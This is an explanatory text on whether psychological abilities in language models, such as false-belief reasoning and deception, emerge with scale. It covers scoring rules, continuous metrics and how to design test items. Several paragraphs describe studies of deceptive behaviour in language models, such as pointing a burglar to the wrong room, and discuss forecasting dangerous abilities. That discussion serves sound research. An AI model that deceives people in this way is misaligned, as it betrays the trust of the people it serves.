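# Testing whether psychological abilities in language models emerge with scale: continuous scores, item response theory and dense model families

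## What it means to say that a psychological ability emerges with scale

Machine psychology studies language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with experiments borrowed from psychology. Papers in the field often report that an ability "emerged", for instance that small or early models could not reason about another person's beliefs but large or recent ones could. The strong form of such an emergence claim adds that the change came suddenly and that nobody could have foreseen it. To test an emergence claim, a researcher needs to know what makes one model larger than another and to decide which of several meanings of "emerged" to use.

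### Language models and their size

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given any text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and computes again. A tester can also use the probabilities without generating a written answer, for example by comparing those of "basket" and "box" after the words "John will look for the cat in the".

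A language model's next-token probabilities depend on its parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. During training, the model computes a probability for each next token in a huge collection of text. The loss for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and each adjustment changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The number of training tokens is the amount of text the model has processed in this way. Developers save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints, and researchers can test a series of them to follow how an ability develops within a single model.

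A model with only this training is a base model, which just continues text. Most people use post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, to give answers that human raters prefer or, for reasoning models, to write out intermediate steps before answering. Post-training can raise a test score without changing the number of parameters. A small base model and a large post-trained one therefore differ in both size and training.

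"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or the amount of training computation, which grows roughly with the product of the first two. Two models can be similar on one measure and differ on another. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out that DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's Gopher but took a similar amount of computation to train. They conclude that no single measure captures scale.

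### The false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced its classic test, the false-belief task, in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that someone else can believe something false.

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave language models a version of the false-belief test with a cat. John puts the cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. The model has to predict where John will look when he comes home and wants to play with the cat. Someone who keeps track only of the cat's location will answer "box", while someone who keeps track of John's belief will answer "basket". GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave "basket" a probability of 99.4%.

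In the true-belief control, John is still in the room when Mark moves the cat, so the right answer becomes "box". A model that had only learned to name the place where a character first put something would pass the false-belief story but fail this control. GPT-4 passed the control by switching its answer to "box".

### The definition of 2022

Wei and colleagues took their general idea of emergence, that enough change in quantity brings a change in kind, from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. For language models, they use a narrower definition, which calls an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. In the pattern they describe, performance stays near random guessing until models reach some critical scale, then climbs well above chance. They argue that, as a result, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from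 the smaller models.

Three-digit addition is a standard example of emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, gave the two marks of emergence their usual names, sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictability means that it does so at a scale nobody foresaw. They named them to argue that most reported jumps come from the way researchers score answers. The 2022 paper's definition of emergence is the most used in the academic literature, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. *Emergence*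 (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, reports that the 2022 paper has been cited more than 5,500 times.

In the same paper, Wei and colleagues caution that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data, for example, may lower it. A threshold stated in billions of parameters therefore describes a particular set of models.

Krakauer and colleagues object to the whole usage. In physics and biology, they argue, a property is emergent when a system organises itself so that a new, shorter description is enough to predict it, just as physicists can use fluid dynamics to predict the flow of water without following each molecule. The change need not be abrupt. They would reserve the word for cases where a model both performs a task well and has formed new, simplified internal representations that account for the performance. That is a reasonable standard,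 but applying it requires looking inside the network, and psychology papers on emergence have mostly worked with test scores.

### How psychologists have worded the claim

Researchers in machine psychology have written about emergent abilities from early on. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) lists discovering such abilities among the field's purposes. The two best-known examples both appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, and their wording differs in important ways.

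Kosinski's claim grew more careful with each version. The working paper of March 2023 was titled *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. By August, "may" had become "might". The journal version has a neutral title, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), and its abstract says only that a "ToM-like ability" (ToM is theory of mind) "may have emerged as an unintended by-product" of improving language skills. The abstract of the final preprint kept the stronger phrase "spontaneously emerged". Kosinski never claimed a sudden jump. Even in the section of the preprint with "emergence" in its heading, he describes the progress of the largest GPT-3 models as gradual, and he takes this as a sign that the ability is connected with language proficiency.

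Thilo Hagendorff is blunter in *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024), writing in the abstract that strategies of deception "emerged in state-of-the-art LLMs, but were nonexistent in earlier LLMs". In a typical item, a burglar asks the model which of two rooms holds something expensive, and the model must choose which room to point out. Yet in the preprint, Hagendorff (2023) concedes that it is difficult to define a threshold beyond which a model can deceive. He also compared earlier models with later ones, which differ in much besides size. He tested ten models, most of them from OpenAI's GPT series.

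Kosinski and Hagendorff also make a claim about where the ability came from. Kosinski describes an "unintended by-product", and Hagendorff similarly remarks that deception arose as a side effect of language processing. Jason Wei's later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives as one reason emergent abilities are notable that the people who train a model do not explicitly specify them. This may well be true, but it is a question about training data and training methods, and a graph of scores against scale has no bearing on it. The claim can also be misread to mean that models developed a deceptive aim by themselves. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that Hagendorff's main deception prompts gave the models a goal that only deception could achieve. His results therefore show that generations of models differ in capability, but leave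 open whether any model developed such an aim by itself.

Claims become more definite as other authors repeat them. *Making sense of transformer success* relates Kosinski's findings to size, saying that models with fewer than 100 billion parameters have no theory of mind and that GPT-4, with over a trillion, is level with a seven-year-old child. But Kosinski listed the size of GPT-4 as unknown, and he tested no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so he had no data near 100 billion. Four of his eleven models also had the same estimated size, 175 billion parameters, but did not all get the same score, so something other than the number of parameters affected the scores.

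### Four claims and what would refute them

In its weakest sense, "emerged" means that larger models score higher, which we can call the improvement claim. Few people would be surprised by it, because loss falls steadily as models grow, and most test scores improve as loss falls. A flat or falling curve would refute the claim, provided that the models differ only in scale and the test has enough items to detect a rise. A score gap between an old model and a new one does not establish it, because the developer will also have changed the data and the post-training.

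The absence claim is that small models lack the ability and large models have it, and it can be wrong about either group. If the large models pass the false-belief stories but fail the true-belief controls, they may not have the ability, and the claim is doubtful. If the small models score reliably above chance on the stories and do as well on the controls, they do not lack the ability. This second problem is easy to overlook because a short test can miss a weak ability. On a test of 40 two-option items, a model with a long-run accuracy of 60% will be statistically indistinguishable from a guesser about four times in five.

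Hagendorff's figures show how much judgement it takes to call an ability "nonexistent". One of the models he describes as operating at chance, a version of GPT-3, chose the deceptive option 62.71% of the time. He used at least 480 two-option items, and guessing on that many would seldom give a score more than five percentage points from 50%. The model was therefore probably not just guessing, but the excess need not be a trace of the ability, because the items are variants of a few templates and a quirk in the model's response to one template could produce it. Kosinski, defending his large models against critics, argues that no study can prove that a model lacks theory of mind, just as no number of white swans proves that there are no black ones. The same reasoning applies to the small models that failed his tests.

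The sharpness claim is that the change happens within a narrow range of scale. Models of intermediate size would refute it if their scores rose gradually. The addition scores above go from 8% to 80%, but the larger model has thirteen times as many parameters, and two scores that far apart in scale are consistent with either a steady climb or a sudden jump. A sharp change also doesn't require the ability to be absent in smaller models. A score could jump from 60% to 90%, in which case the smaller models already had the ability in a weaker form.

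Another claim is that nobody could have predicted the change from smaller models. To refute it, someone would have to fit a curve to the small models alone, predict the large model's score with a margin of error, and turn out to be right. Krakauer and colleagues reasonably ask what "cannot be predicted" means, since a failed forecast is evidence only against the method that produced it. Wei and colleagues discuss a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at its largest size, and its developers suspected the model's design or its training objective. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested. Extrapolating from GPT-3's accuracy would not have predicted this, but the example doesn't show whether a finer measure would have.

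Sharpness and unpredictability can occur separately, though researchers often conflate them. Water boils abruptly, but at a known temperature. A gradual improvement in performance can still be unexpected if it begins only at large scale.

### Why the difference matters

How an ability emerges matters to psychologists partly because it bears on whether their own tests work. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) summarizes Kosinski's controversial conclusion as either theory of mind emerged in language models or the classic tasks do not measure it. The way scores change with scale bears on that choice. If false-belief scores rise smoothly along with general reading comprehension, the simplest explanation is that the task draws heavily on comprehension, and a high score is weak evidence of anything specific to beliefs. If false-belief scores jump at a scale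 where other language scores continue their earlier trend, the jump needs a more specific explanation. The pattern also affects how to interpret the comparison with children's ages, which Kosinski makes and others repeat, because a jump suggests a developmental stage while a gradual rise suggests practice.

People who forecast what models will do have a more practical interest in emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the topic worries safety researchers because if abilities can appear without warning, so can dangerous ones. Berti and colleagues give manipulation and the spread of misinformation as examples. If an ability such as deception improves smoothly and predictably, a developer can measure it in small, cheap models and estimate how strong it will be in a large one before paying to train it. If it appears in a sharp and unpredictable jump, its absence in small models doesn't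 show that a larger one will lack it, and the developer has to test every new model. The most serious mistake would be to conclude from a coarse test that small models lack a dangerous ability when they have it in a weak form, because a finer test would have given the developer warning.

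## How a scoring rule can create or hide a jump

A threshold score counts each answer as right or wrong. The probabilities a model gives to possible answers can change a lot before its answer changes, so the model may improve steadily for a long time while its threshold score stays flat and then jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues used this to explain many reported cases of emergence. Their main examples come from arithmetic, but psychological tests have the same weakness. In Kosinski's work on false beliefs, changing the items and scoring rule changed which models seemed to have the ability.

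### From smooth loss to a leap in accuracy

In many kinds of neural network, loss falls as a power law when the network grows, which means that every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues start from there. For a model with *N* parameters, they write the loss per token as

loss(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^α

where *c* and α are constants and α is negative, so that the loss shrinks as *N* grows. Since loss is −log *p*, the probability of producing the correct token is

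*p*(*N*) = exp(−loss(*N*))

and this rises smoothly too. Now suppose that the answer to a sum is *L* tokens long and that the researcher gives credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent of one another, the chance of full credit is

accuracy(*N*) ≈ *p*(*N*)^*L*

For an answer of five tokens, this gives the following figures.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Probability that all five are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
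|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

If a five-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, and token errors are independent, raising the per-token probability of being right from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to accuracy, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by one each time.

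Accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens equals exp(−*L* × loss), so a model needs a fifth of the loss to be as accurate on five tokens as on one. If loss follows a power law in model size, the model must be larger by some fixed factor to reach that loss. Longer answers therefore shift the whole curve to the right on a graph with a logarithmic size axis, without making it steeper. Small models end up on the flat stretch at the bottom, where their scores are hard to tell from zero.

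The three-digit addition scores from the previous section (1%, 8% and 80%) fit this account fairly well. If the formula holds, the negative logarithm of accuracy should follow a power law. This value was 4.6 for the model with 6 billion parameters and 2.5 for the one with 13 billion. Extending that power law to 175 billion parameters gives a forecast of about 70%, or 60% to 83% allowing for rounding in the two smaller scores. The actual score of 80% is within that range. The scores are therefore compatible with a single unbroken trend, though a forecast made afterwards from two points doesn't prove that anybody would have got it right beforehand.

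### Tests on arithmetic and on BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure the models improved steadily with size.

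They also generated more test problems, since a short test can miss a weak ability. On the longer tests, all the models scored above chance, even under exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as *p*^*L* predicts. The researchers acknowledge that the tokens of a real answer are not independent, but the approximation still reproduced the shape of the curves.

Four models are limited evidence of smoothness. None had between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and a jump in that gap would have produced much the same graph.

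For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Jason Wei had compiled a list of the cases that looked emergent. More than 92% of them occurred under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. We would expect this pattern if threshold scores create the leaps, but the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use these two metrics. If most do, then most emergent cases would fall under them whatever the cause. Chance may also have contributed, since 220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten model families make nearly 90,000 combinations in which to find a leap.

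A more direct test used LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped as the models grew when measured by multiple-choice grade. They scored the same outputs again with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score squares the difference between the probability a model gives each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), then adds up the squares, so lower is better.

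The researchers also produced a jump deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a cutoff they had chosen, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

### Two-option items and the spread between them

Many psychological items ask the model to choose between two words, so the length of the answer has no effect, but the scoring still uses a threshold. In the story about John and the cat, the log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "basket" to the probability of "box". The threshold is zero, and the log odds are above it when the model prefers "basket". If the probability of "basket" rises from 0.45 to 0.55 and that of "box" falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the log odds move only from −0.2 to 0.2, but the score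 on the item goes from 0 to 1. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that a threshold score can jump even if the underlying quantity never changes by more than a tiny amount from one model to the next.

On a test with many items, the shape of the accuracy curve depends on how much the items differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines accuracy as the probability that an underlying score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that a model's log odds vary from item to item according to a normal distribution with a certain mean and standard deviation (SD). The model gets an item right when its log odds are above zero, so

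accuracy = Φ(mean/SD)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The table shows what happens to accuracy when the mean rises steadily from −1 to 1.

| Mean log odds | Accuracy, SD 0.5 | Accuracy, SD 1 | Accuracy, SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| −0.5 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

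The models in all three columns make the same progress on average. With an SD of 0.5 they seem to go from almost total failure to almost total success, but with an SD of 3 they barely seem to improve. This matters for psychology because researchers often write items by filling different names and objects into one template. A model's log odds are likely to be similar on such items, so its answers will tend to change from wrong to right together.

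A threshold score can also hide a jump, as the table shows. Suppose the mean log odds jump from −1 to 1 between two neighbouring model sizes. With an SD of 3, accuracy rises only from 0.37 to 0.63, and on a 40-item test each of those figures has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Most readers would take that for a modest improvement.

Averaging can hide changes even when the score is continuous. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) divided the questions of several benchmarks by difficulty and scored them with a variant of the Brier score. As models grew, performance on the easy questions rose and then dipped, while performance on the hard ones fell and then recovered, before both improved. Where the two trends cancel out, the average stays flat and then rises sharply. On one hard question containing the word "doesn't", small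 models put a high probability on an answer that would have been right without the negation. Something similar could easily happen with false-belief stories, where a model that gets better at tracking where an object really is may at first put more probability on the wrong answer.

### All-or-nothing scoring of false-belief tasks

Kosinski's study combines two-option items with a strict scoring rule. Each of its 40 tasks consists of eight short scenarios: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and a reversed version of each of the four with the two locations or contents swapped. Each scenario has two prompts, one about the facts ("The cat jumps out of the") and one about the character's belief ("John will look for the cat in the"). In the published paper, Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model solved all eight scenarios, so a model had to complete all 16 prompts correctly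 to get any credit for a task.

Under this rule, Kosinski found that the small and early models solved none of the tasks. Davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 from January 2022, solved 5%. Its successor, davinci-003, solved 20%, as did GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT. GPT-4 solved 75%.

If the 16 prompts were independent and equally hard, the share of solved tasks would be the accuracy on a single prompt raised to the power 16. An accuracy of 0.90 gives 19% and an accuracy of 0.98 gives 72%, close to the figures for davinci-003 and GPT-4. On this reading, the large gap arises because davinci-003 makes about one and a half mistakes per task, while GPT-4 makes about one mistake in every three tasks. A score of zero is also compatible with fairly high accuracy on single prompts, since a model that completed 70% of prompts correctly would solve none of the 40 tasks about seven times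 in eight.

The 16 prompts in a task are not independent or equally hard, which affects the estimate in two opposite ways. The prompts share the same characters and objects, so a model that can't make sense of a story will probably get several of them wrong. Its mistakes then bunch together in some tasks, and it can solve 20% of the tasks with an average accuracy well below 0.90. But the prompts about the facts are probably easier than those about beliefs, and unequal difficulty raises the average accuracy needed to solve a given share of tasks. If davinci-003 made no mistakes about the facts, an accuracy of 0.82 on the eight belief prompts would be enough to solve 20% of the tasks, and its average over all 16 would be 0.91.

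Without the individual answers, we can only set limits on the share of prompts each model completed correctly. For a model that solves 20% of the tasks, that share must be between 20% and 95%, where the upper limit assumes a single mistake in every failed task. For a model that solves 75%, the limits are 75% and 98%. These ranges overlap, so the published percentages alone don't prove that GPT-4 completed more prompts correctly than davinci-003, although it very probably did. Kosinski has put his code and tasks online, and anyone repeating the test can report the results prompt by prompt.

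Averaging over the prompts would give a high score to a model that ignores beliefs. Suppose a model always tracks the cat's location correctly and predicts that John will look there, whatever John has seen. It would get all eight factual prompts right, and also the six belief prompts in the true-belief controls, where John's belief matches reality. It would fail only the two belief prompts in the false-belief stories, so it would average 14 out of 16, or 88%, without any sensitivity to beliefs. Kosinski's rule would correctly give it zero. That strict rule is a good defence against shortcuts like this but a poor measure of progress. The difference in log odds between a false-belief story and its control would measure progress better, because a model that ignores beliefs can't improve it by tracking the cat's location.

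Kosinski's own results show how much depends on such choices. In the first version of the study, from February 2023, Kosinski required six correct answers per task (three prompts for a story and three for its reversed version) and used no true-belief controls. The original davinci model from 2020 solved about 30% of the tasks, davinci-002 solved 70% and davinci-003 more than 90%. Revising the stories in response to reviewers' comments lowered davinci-003's score to 60%, and adding the controls lowered it to 20%. Together, the two changes lowered GPT-4's score only from 95% to 75%. In the first version, the ability seems to appear with the models of 2022. In the final version, those models mostly fail, and the largest increase comes with GPT-4 in 2023. Part of the drop in scores reflects better controls, which exposed models that had passed for the wrong reasons, and part comes simply from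 requiring more correct answers, but the percentages don't show how much each contributed.

### Turning points that remain under continuous scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some jumps that remained under a continuous score, which suggests that threshold scores don't explain every jump. They trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text, with the same architecture and tokenizer. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers tested checkpoints about every 43 billion training tokens. They plotted test scores against the loss on the training text rather than against model size.

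Models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one with the same loss. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. (A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.11 for the correct next token. The figure applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens.)

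Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous scores for two of the four, the exam benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the correct option stayed flat and then began to rise at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score also improved before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, if each letter is correct equally often. A model that always gives every option 0.25 is also guessing, but it is less confident and gets 0.75. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores only moved towards 0.75, and they became better than guessing at about the same point as the other two measures did.

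Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. They infer that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier scores by the number of options, calculate the score expected from guessing on each of the four tasks shown, and conclude that only the largest LaMDA model beat it. If they are right, the smooth curves that replaced the jumps mostly show models becoming less confident in their guesses. The inference about the division is only a hypothesis, but even if it is wrong, a graph of a continuous score needs a line marking the score expected from guessing.

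Du and colleagues found that on MMLU and C-Eval an ability was absent, by three measures, in models with a high loss and present in models with a lower one. This supports the absence claim, and it means that extrapolating the flat stretch would have missed the rise. It gives less support to the sharpness claim, because scores climbed gradually after the turning point. Scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar question format, improved from the start. This counts against the possibility that the format caused the flat stretch because small models couldn't match an answer to its letter. Du and colleagues suggest instead that MMLU is harder.

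They also criticise studies that track only the probability of the correct answer, because it can rise together with the probability of the wrong answer. For example, after "John will look for the cat in the", a small model might give "basket" and "box" a probability of 0.01 each, while a larger one gives them 0.3 each. The larger model has learned that the sentence is about containers. The probability of the right answer has risen thirtyfold, but the log odds between the two words are still zero, so the larger model is no better at tracking John's beliefs.

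A continuous score can remove the appearance of a sudden jump and still be hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the mirage paper, tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely each question's score followed the amount of training computation. On a set of science questions, its main example, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. When the score compared that answer with the wrong options, the share fell to 40%. The Brier score made little further difference, and accuracy was worse still. Forecasting a multiple-choice score therefore also requires forecasting what happens to the wrong answers. Evidence that abilities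 do not emerge sharply does not automatically show that they are predictable.

More recent work has found abrupt changes in continuous scores within single training runs. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), models switched abruptly between ways of responding, even when the researchers scored them by the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. Performance on ten ordinary benchmarks was stable over the same period, so general noise in the models is an unlikely cause. However, a switch during one model's training does not by itself show that there will be a jump between a smaller model and a larger one. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others.

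### What a smooth curve leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues state in the mirage paper that language models may well have emergent abilities and that their argument concerns some previous claims, though people sometimes cite the paper as proof that emergent abilities are not real. A smooth curve shows that an ability grew gradually, not that the large models lack it or that it is trivial. In the five-token example, the model with a per-token probability of 0.95 gets 77% of its sums right and the one with 0.5 gets 3%. That difference matters to anyone who needs the sums done, however gradually it arose.

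Wei argues similarly in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that for arithmetic only the right answer matters. In the same article, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that the mirage paper gives no way to predict which metrics will show a sudden improvement, or when, so in this sense the abilities remain unpredictable. Both objections seem fair, and they apply to psychological abilities too. If a chatbot has to anticipate what a user mistakenly believes, a slightly higher probability on the right answer helps little until it changes what the chatbot writes. A threshold score may therefore be the better choice for measuring what a model can do for its users, though it is usually the worse one for studying how the ability developed.

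A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes on individual items. If the answer to each of 40 stories flips from wrong to right abruptly, but at a different model size for each story, the average over all 40 will rise gradually. The average could also rise gradually because the log odds on every story rise slowly together, which would be a very different kind of development. Telling the two apart requires the log odds for each story at each model size.

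## Writing test items and controls

Better scoring shows how a model's answers change with scale, but not why. Larger models are better at many things, including following a plot, remembering which places a text has mentioned and recognising a familiar kind of puzzle, and any of these can raise a false-belief score. Testers therefore need items on which these skills either don't help or produce a visible pattern in the answers.

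### Sixteen versions of one story

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of false-belief stories that is a good template for test items. In each scenario, one character puts an object in a start location and another character moves it to an end location. The model has to complete the last sentence, which is about where the first character believes the object is. The researchers wrote 16 versions of each of the 12 scenarios, 192 passages in total.

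One scenario begins roughly like this. Sean stops reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna comes in. The table gives the four main versions of the rest of the story, with the correct answers.

| Rest of the story | "Sean thinks the book is in the" | "Sean goes to get the book from the" |
|---|---|---|
| False belief: Sean goes to the kitchen for some food. Anna then moves the book from the box to the basket. Sean returns and wants to read on. | box | box |
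| True belief: Sean watches Anna move the book from the box to the basket. He then goes to the kitchen for some food, returns and wants to read on. | basket | basket |

Sean leaves the room in both stories, so his leaving doesn't reveal the answer. The answer depends on whether he leaves before or after Anna moves the book.

The rows of the table differ in knowledge state and the columns in knowledge cue. The other two factors are which location the passage mentions first and which it mentions last. In these passages the box comes first and the basket last. In other versions, Sean picks up the sweater before he puts down the book, or Anna moves the book "to the basket from the box". Every passage mentions each location twice. Crossing the four factors, each with two levels, gives the 16 versions.

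The next table shows what a model would score if it followed a simple rule and paid no attention to what Sean knows.

| Rule | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes" | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes" | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the start location | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Name the object's real location | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Name the location mentioned first (or last) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
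| Name the start location after "thinks" and the real one after "goes" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

False-belief stories alone can't show the ability, because a model could pass them by following the first rule. None of these rules does better than guessing on the whole set, but models that answer in very different ways can all average 50%, so a tester should report the score for each of the four conditions.

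A model could easily pick up the rule about "thinks" from ordinary text. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) points out that people tend to say "Alex thinks" when they doubt what Alex believes or know it to be wrong, and "Alex knows" when they are sure it is right. A model may therefore learn to expect a mistaken belief after "thinks". If all the items ended with "thinks", this habit would look like skill on the false-belief stories.

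The set leaves two gaps. One is that it doesn't fully control for where things usually belong. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman, gives the example of a fork moved from the kitchen to the bedroom. A model might predict that the fork's owner will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. In the 192 passages, this expectation raises scores on one knowledge state and lowers them equally on the other, so it doesn't raise the overall average. It can still create a difference between false-belief and true-belief scores, because the 16 versions never swap the start and end locations. Adding the swap, as Kosinski did in his reversed stories, would remove this problem.

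Counterbalancing also can't rule out that a model relies on words that go with certain answers. In the Sean story, a model could answer correctly by linking "watches" to the end location, without working out what Sean believes. The story has to convey somehow what Sean saw, so testers need other kinds of item to exclude this.

### Why 192 passages are not 192 observations

The 16 versions of the Sean story share two people, a book, a box and a basket. If a model has some peculiar expectation about books and baskets, it can affect all 16 answers. Suppose that a model's results on any two versions of the same scenario have a correlation of ρ. With *m* versions per scenario, *n* passages are then worth

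*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table applies this formula to 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. The margins of error are for an accuracy near 50%.

| Correlation between versions | Independent passages the set is worth | Margin of error (percentage points) | Scenarios needed for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 192 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 14 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 21 | 51 |
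| 1 | 12 | 28 | 96 |

Adding new scenarios helps more than adding new versions of existing ones. If versions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2, one scenario is never worth more than five independent passages, however many versions it has. Fifty scenarios with eight versions each, a reasonable size for a new test, would be worth about 167 independent passages and bring the margin of error down to 8 points.

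The problem is worse within a single condition. The 48 false-belief passages that end with "thinks" come from 12 scenarios, each with four versions that differ only in the order they mention the locations. If that order doesn't affect a model's answers, the 48 passages provide only 12 independent observations.

Comparing each false-belief story with its own control uses the data better, because a language model's expectations about books and baskets affect both stories and largely cancel out. The difference between the two can still vary across scenarios, so Trott and colleagues use a mixed-effects regression, which estimates how much the effect of knowledge state varies. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' main regression includes a term for model family but not for scenario, so its margins of error are probably too narrow for conclusions about new stories.

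The variety of test items matters as well as their number. All 12 scenarios have the same plot, in which someone moves an object, and a hundred more like them would still only show how a model handles that plot. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) reused the set on 41 models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, and they recommend a wider range of situations for this reason.

### Questions about plain facts

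A model that can't follow the story will fail the belief question even if it can reason about beliefs. To check for this, Trott and colleagues also asked where the object was at the start and where it was at the end. GPT-3 answered both questions correctly on 86% of items. In a study of scale, it is best to plot the scores on these questions next to the belief scores. Dropping the passages on which a model got the facts wrong is riskier, because each model would then be scored on a different set of passages.

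The same questions affect the comparison with people. Trott and colleagues gave one passage each to 1,156 online participants, and 513 of them got at least one factual question wrong, mostly by naming a place that was neither of the two locations. Accuracy on the belief question was 82.7% among the 613 people who remained after all exclusions, compared with 55.8% among all participants. The researchers reasonably prefer the higher figure, but even attentive adults didn't score 100%, so a tester who assumes perfect human accuracy will set the wrong standard for models.

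### Small changes to the story

If a model works out what a character believes, its answer should change when the story gives the character a new way of finding out the truth. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested this with davinci-003, the best model in the first version of Kosinski's study. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that she would believe the label. Ullman then made the bag transparent, and the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

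He also changed the story about John and the cat, for example by making the containers transparent or by having Mark phone John to say he would move the cat. The model still predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket, where he had left it. The simplest change was to ask about Mark, who had moved the cat himself. The model gave a probability of 99% that Mark, too, thought it was in the basket. A question about a second character is easy to add to any test, and it detects models that have only learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

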